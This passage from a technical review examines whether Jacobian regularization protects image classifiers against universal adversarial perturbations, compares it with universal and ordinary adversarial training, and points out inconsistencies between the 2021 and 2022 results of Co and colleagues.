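that is, when a is above about 18%. For JR alone the threshold is 38%. On MNIST the combined model comes out ahead once 2.5% of inputs are under attack, so there the case for it is much easier to make. Co and colleagues do say that defenders can change the weights to suit their own risks.

### Conflicting results for the same network

The 2022 figures also conflict with those from 2021. In 2021, the LeNet with λ = 0.05 had a clean accuracy of 90.85% on Fashion-MNIST, and Co and colleagues called the loss of accuracy negligible for λ up to 0.1. In 2022, their JR-only model with λ = 0.10 had 79.0%, almost 12 points lower. They cite the 2021 paper for the point that too much regularization harms accuracy, but do not explain why a small amount now lowers it so much.

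The missing factor C is one possible cause, since a program that includes it and one that omits it would apply penalties that differ tenfold at the same λ. But it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 2021 paper plots Fashion-MNIST accuracy for λ up to 1 on an axis marked from 86% to 90%, so even a tenfold stronger penalty seems to have left accuracy well above 79%. Selection could also contribute, because the 2022 table shows the JR-only model with the best combined score, not the best clean accuracy.

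Selection also has a problem as an explanation, however, because the 2021 network would have had a better combined score than the best JR-only model of 2022. It classified 70.04% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly under attack at ε = 0.15, and should do at least as well at 0.10. Even if it got every image wrong at 0.20 and 0.25, its UAP accuracy would average 35.0%, and its combined score would be 62.9%. The best JR-only model of 2022 scored 55.1%, and the best ensemble 63.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the 2021 network, because the later attacks used the worst of 50 seeds, but a stronger attack cannot lower clean accuracy. If the 2021 figures are right, much of the ensembles' apparent advantage over JR alone on Fashion-MNIST comes from an unusually weak JR-only model.

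In other work on MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy at λ = 0.01, while Jakubovitz and Giryes saw a loss of 0.64 points at λ = 0.1. That loss grew only to 0.73 points when they applied the penalty from the start of training. Both figures are far below 12 points, but MNIST is also the easier dataset.

### Why a strong penalty costs accuracy

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable once the penalty is strong enough. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance d apart, and the network classifies each correctly with a gap of m between the two classes' logits. The difference between those logits has to change by 2m from one image to the other, so the Jacobian's Frobenius norm must be at least √2 × m/d somewhere between them. The closer together two classes lie, the steeper the network has to be between them. Fashion-MNIST has separate classes for shirts, T-shirts, pullovers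 and coats, which can look very similar at 28 × 28 pixels. This may be why JR reduces accuracy more there than on handwritten digits.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make a similar argument about networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If the correct class probabilities change sharply over a short distance, a network with a low limit cannot reproduce the change, so it learns a smoothed version and spreads its probability too evenly over the classes. In one of their experiments, the networks' confidence matched their accuracy best at a limit of about 32, and a network with a limit of 1 was much less accurate. A review of such networks, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), describes the same trade-off in the choice of loss, where settings that protect against larger perturbations reduce clean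 accuracy more.

Jacobian regularization is a softer constraint because it penalizes the Jacobian only at the training images. In principle, a network's output could therefore change little near each image and sharply between images. This would preserve clean accuracy and protect against small perturbations, but larger ones would reach the regions where the output changes sharply. The 2021 results are consistent with this explanation, although nobody measured the Jacobians between images.

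When the Jacobian penalty is too strong, it can shrink the gaps between a network's logits. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, consider the extreme case of a piecewise linear network whose Jacobian is zero. Its logits around an image are then constants, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, keeps those constants small, so the gaps between them are small too. To test this, Walker and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images with adversarial training, weight decay and Jacobian penalties of different strengths. Under weak penalties, the Jacobians grew during training. Only strong penalties drove them to zero, and accuracy then fell severely.

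The same pull appears in networks that classify an image by comparing it with stored examples. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that as the classification loss falls, the network spreads the classes further apart and becomes more sensitive to its input. Test accuracy hardly changed with the weight of the penalty in those experiments, so a moderate penalty does not always reduce accuracy. But a penalty can also be too weak to add much robustness. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the Frobenius penalty left clean accuracy at about 75.5% and raised accuracy under a per-input attack only from 11.7% to 13.3%.

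### The scale of the evidence

All the UAP results for JR in the 2021 and 2022 papers come from LeNet on 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images in ten classes. These images are far smaller than the ImageNet photographs used in the first work on UAPs. Neither paper's results table gives the spread between repeated training runs, which would have helped settle the conflict over clean accuracy.

The networks that Co and colleagues tested may not match their theory. They derive their bound for piecewise linear classifiers, but they took their version of LeNet from Hoffman and colleagues, who used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function, between its layers. Unless Co and colleagues changed that, the linear approximation was not exact for the networks they tested, however small the perturbation.

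## How Jacobian regularization compares with adversarial training

Researchers usually compare new defences with adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* still calls it "the most effective empirical defense", although it takes a lot of computation and gives no formal guarantee. In 2021 Co and colleagues compared JR with a version of adversarial training designed for UAPs and reported that networks trained with JR were more robust and had higher clean accuracy.

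### A min-max problem

Ordinary adversarial training looks for network weights w that solve

minimize over w: (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

where L is the classification loss. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The defender then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. Each step needs its own backward pass, which makes the method slow.

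A universal attacker has to use the same δ for every image, so the maximum moves outside the sum:

minimize over w: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ)

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) point out that a universal attacker can never do better than a per-input attacker, who can choose the same δ for every input. Ordinary adversarial training therefore protects against UAPs too, but it prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary. For example, the first and third toy images, both buses, are equally fragile but in different directions. A perturbation of length 0.106 is enough to flip either one, but a single perturbation that flips both needs a length of 0.150. With a limit of 0.12, a per-input attacker can fool the network on both images, while a universal attacker can fool it on only one.

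Computing a new UAP from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, avoid this by keeping one δ throughout training and updating it once per mini-batch:

1. Add the current δ to the images and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Average the gradient of the loss with respect to δ over the mini-batch, and change each pixel value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
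3. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.

Universal adversarial training (UAT) takes about twice as long as normal training, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about four times as long as UAT. A faster variant of UAT gets both gradients from one backward pass and adds almost no time to normal training, but it protects less. On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy under UAPs was 42.0% after UAT, 28.3% after the faster variant and 3.9% after normal training.

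Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a δ updated in this way could change fast enough to match the changing weights. It seems able to, since each step is as large as the limit ε and a pixel can go from +ε to −ε in two updates. But one coarse step per mini-batch may still give a weaker attack than a full search would.

### The 2021 comparison

Co and colleagues trained LeNet with UAT at ε = 0.20 on MNIST and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, the same limits they used for the attacks. The table compares the results with those for JR at λ = 0.05.

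| | MNIST: UAT | MNIST: JR | Fashion-MNIST: UAT | Fashion-MNIST: JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1.81% | 0.90% | 16.66% | 9.15% |
| Untargeted UER | 27.49% | 20.47% | 34.10% | 29.96% |
| Average TSR | 24.05% | 21.57% | 26.64% | 30.59% |

They concluded that JR achieves "better robustness than UAT without damaging clean accuracy". That is true of three of the four attack measures. The exception is on Fashion-MNIST, where targeted UAPs succeed about four percentage points less often against UAT than against JR. They don't mention this in the paper's discussion.

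The untargeted result on Fashion-MNIST is also less clear than it looks, because the UER includes errors the network makes without the UAP. The UAP raises the UAT network's error by 17.4 points, from 16.66% to 34.10%, and the JR network's by 20.8 points. UAT therefore resists both kinds of attack better on this dataset, and JR has the lower UER only because it starts with far fewer errors. Still, total error is what matters to someone using the network, and JR's is lower. On MNIST, JR does better by both measures.

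The case for JR on Fashion-MNIST therefore depends on clean accuracy, the figure that changed most between the group's two papers. The UAT network classified 83.3% of clean images correctly, well below the 90.85% reported for JR in 2021 but above the 79.0% reported in 2022 for JR alone with λ = 0.10.

### Whether the baseline was a fair one

Shafahi and colleagues, who invented UAT, found that it reduced clean accuracy much less than in the 2021 comparison. On CIFAR-10, they reported 93.50% clean accuracy with UAT, against 95.2% with normal training, and 91.8% accuracy under UAPs, against 9.2%. Clean error rose by about a third, whereas in the 2021 comparison it roughly doubled. The two results are compatible because the CIFAR-10 experiments used a much larger network and an ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.03. The 2021 limits were five to six times larger. Shafahi and colleagues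 give no results for UAT on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST that would allow a direct comparison.

Still, JR had more chances to do well in this comparison, because Co and colleagues tried several values of λ but report only one UAT network per dataset and describe no tuning of it. A defender could tune UAT by training with a smaller ε, mixing clean images into the training loss, or changing the rule for updating δ. On CIFAR-10, replacing the fixed-size step with the Adam optimizer raised UAT's clean accuracy to 94.28% and lowered its accuracy under UAPs by only 0.2 points.

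Mummadi and colleagues use a method called shared adversarial training, which splits each mini-batch into small groups and uses PGD to compute one perturbation per group. Groups of one image give ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups come closer to the universal problem with the same amount of computation. For a more thorough search, Mummadi and colleagues trained networks with nine perturbation limits and four weightings of clean against attacked images, then plotted clean accuracy against robustness. They measured robustness as the smallest pixel change, out of 255, with which a UAP could make the network misclassify 75% of images.

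That figure was 14.9 for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with 93.25% clean accuracy. Using groups of 64 images raised it to 22.7 without reducing accuracy, and to 44.1 if clean accuracy was allowed to fall to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training gave a figure about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy. On 200 classes of ImageNet, the figure rose from 8.4 to 25.6 while clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

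So adversarial training can give some protection against UAPs without reducing clean accuracy, and defenders can partly choose how much accuracy to sacrifice for more. A fair comparison with JR would need a trade-off curve for each method. The 2021 table has only one point for UAT on each dataset, so we can't tell whether UAT could achieve a better trade-off.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

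The two defences are more closely related than they look. If the network is linear across the whole region that the attacker can reach, the change in the logits is exactly J(x)δ, and therefore

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q = ε × ‖J(x)‖_{p,q}

The (p, q) operator norm on the right is the largest change in the logits, measured in the ℓq norm, that a perturbation of ℓp size 1 can cause. With p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm. The spectral norm for the first toy image is 4, so a perturbation of Euclidean size 0.1 or less can change the logits by at most 0.4. Training the network to keep this largest change small is the same as penalizing the norm.

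Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that the equivalence extends to the attack algorithm. Each PGD step passes the current perturbation forward through the network and a gradient back, which amounts to multiplying by the Jacobian J and then by its transpose. In the limit of infinite step size, these steps become the power method.

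JR penalizes the sum of all the squared singular values, while adversarial training of this kind, with p = q = 2, penalizes only the largest. A network with ten classes has at most ten non-zero singular values at each image, so the two norms can't be very far apart:

σ(J) ≤ ‖J‖F ≤ √10 × σ(J) ≈ 3.16 × σ(J)

Roth and colleagues expected the Frobenius penalty to work less well because it captures the attacker's best direction only indirectly. Their description of the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values overstates the weight of the small ones. When they tuned a spectral penalty to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the two methods were equally robust. The spectral penalty also took as much computation as adversarial training, so it lacked JR's main practical advantage.

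A later comparison does not support the expectation that the spectral penalty would do better. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Tsyganov and colleagues measured 20.7% accuracy under a short PGD attack with the Frobenius penalty, 20.0% with the spectral penalty and 20.2% with neither. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

The theorem concerns per-input attacks, but the same reasoning extends to a shared perturbation δ. In the linear case, if the loss sums the squared logit changes over the images, training against δ would penalize the spectral norm of the stacked Jacobian, while JR penalizes its Frobenius norm. The ratio between these norms can be much larger than for a single Jacobian. For 28 × 28 images, the stacked Jacobian can have up to 784 non-zero singular values, so its Frobenius norm can be up to 28 times its spectral norm.

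Universal training can therefore succeed in a way that JR does not directly reward, by turning the Jacobians of different images away from each other without making any of them smaller. As the first and third toy images showed, this lowers the spectral norm of the stack but not its Frobenius norm. A network trained this way could resist UAPs and remain easy to attack one image at a time.

Shafahi and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Their UAT network had 91.8% accuracy under UAPs but only 17.2% under a per-input PGD attack. A network trained against per-input PGD attacks had 86.1% accuracy under UAPs and 45.8% under the PGD attack.

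The equivalence fails when ε is large enough for the Jacobian to change between x and x + δ. Roth and colleagues found that in networks trained with either method, the linear approximation stayed accurate up to the perturbation size used in training, but normally trained networks were much less linear. In the 2021 MNIST experiments, perturbations could reach a Euclidean length of 5.6. At such distances, adversarial training has an advantage because it measures the loss at the point the attacker reaches, while JR measures only the slope at x.

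The equivalence also depends on the loss. UAT uses cross-entropy, for which the attack follows the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The attack is therefore the perturbation that most lowers the probability of the true class, which may not be the one that moves the logits furthest. For the first toy image, part of JR's penalty falls on the harmless "one up, one down" direction, which cross-entropy ignores.

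### Per-input attacks on larger networks

Adversarial training made networks much more robust than JR did on CIFAR-10. Le, Tariq and Woo (2023), in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*, trained the same type of wide residual network with each method and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The JR network correctly classified 84.99% of clean images and 22.67% of attacked images, compared with 86.54% and 46.67% for the adversarially trained network. The JR network had smaller loss gradients, even at the attacked images, so small gradients are not enough to make a network robust. This is perhaps because a network can also get small gradients by shrinking all its logits.

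A related penalty came much closer to matching adversarial training on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalized the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a single weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows, so it takes less computation than the full matrix, and it takes the true label into account. They measured the gradient's size by the sum of its absolute values, which is the appropriate norm when the attacker's perturbation has an ℓ∞ limit.

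They tested a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, 48 of 49 earlier defences were less accurate under AutoAttack than originally reported.

| Training of the Swin Transformer | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
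| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty needed about 63% of the computing time of adversarial training. Its accuracy falls further behind as ε grows, from 0.4 to 4.5 points, as one would expect of a method that only uses the slope at the clean image. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at the largest ε to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

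These results depended on the network's activation function, the non-linear function applied between layers. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and makes the network piecewise linear. With the gradient penalty, a ResNet-50 using ReLU reached only 6.82% accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy fell to 16.94%. Adversarial training reached 31.60% under attack. With the smooth function GeLU, the gradient penalty reached 30.00% under attack and adversarial training reached 32.64%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that training with the penalty has to differentiate the gradient, which in a ReLU network jumps from one linear region to the next.

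This matters for JR because it also penalizes first derivatives. If Co and colleagues kept the smooth activation function of the original LeNet, their good results may not carry over to ReLU networks at the penalty strengths that large images require.

Tsyganov and colleagues instead tried penalizing the two-to-infinity norm, which is the Euclidean length of a matrix's longest row. They write the Jacobian with one row per input value, so the penalty acts on whichever input value affects the logits most. Accuracy under the two-step PGD attack was 14.5% on CIFAR-100, against 13.3% for the Frobenius penalty, and 23.4% on TinyImageNet, against 20.7%. The gains are small, the attack is weak, and the comparison does not include adversarial training. The norm also doesn't fit the usual UAPs well. By the theorem of Roth and colleagues, it corresponds to an attacker with a limit on the total size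 of the pixel changes, who does best by changing only one pixel.

### Universal attacks on larger networks

Per-input results are relevant to UAPs because a universal attacker is never stronger than a per-input one with the same perturbation limit. If AutoAttack came close to the worst case, the Swin Transformer with the gradient penalty would keep at least about half its accuracy under any UAP with ε = 4/255. However, the usual limit for UAPs on ImageNet is 10/255, and a defence that does better than another against per-input attacks can do worse against UAPs.

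Mummadi and colleagues saw such a reversal on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. To make the network output a street scene of their choice, per-input attackers needed a change of about 11 out of 255 after ordinary adversarial training, but only 5.9 after shared adversarial training. Universal attackers needed 62.5 and 111.7, respectively. Their explanation is that a per-input perturbation can erase what is in the image, such as the edge of a windowsill, while a universal one can only add new patterns because the attacker doesn't know the image in advance.

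Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested UAPs on larger networks, including three trained on ImageNet. They observed that a UAP makes a few features dominate the network's deeper layers, so the entropy there, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread, is unusually low. Their method is a form of adversarial training that perturbs clean images to lower this entropy, instead of raising the loss, and then fine-tunes the network to classify them correctly. The method needs at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes per network on average.

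Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted UAPs fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. The main tests appear to reuse UAPs computed against the original networks, so an attacker who computed new ones against the repaired networks might do better.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned six of the networks with adversarial training. Untargeted PGD training, with the same amount of data and number of attack steps, left an attack success rate of 45.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version, cut the success rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

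They did not include a Jacobian penalty in these comparisons. Le and colleagues, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and Tsyganov and colleagues tested such penalties on larger networks, but used per-input attacks. None of these experiments measures how well JR protects a large network against UAPs.
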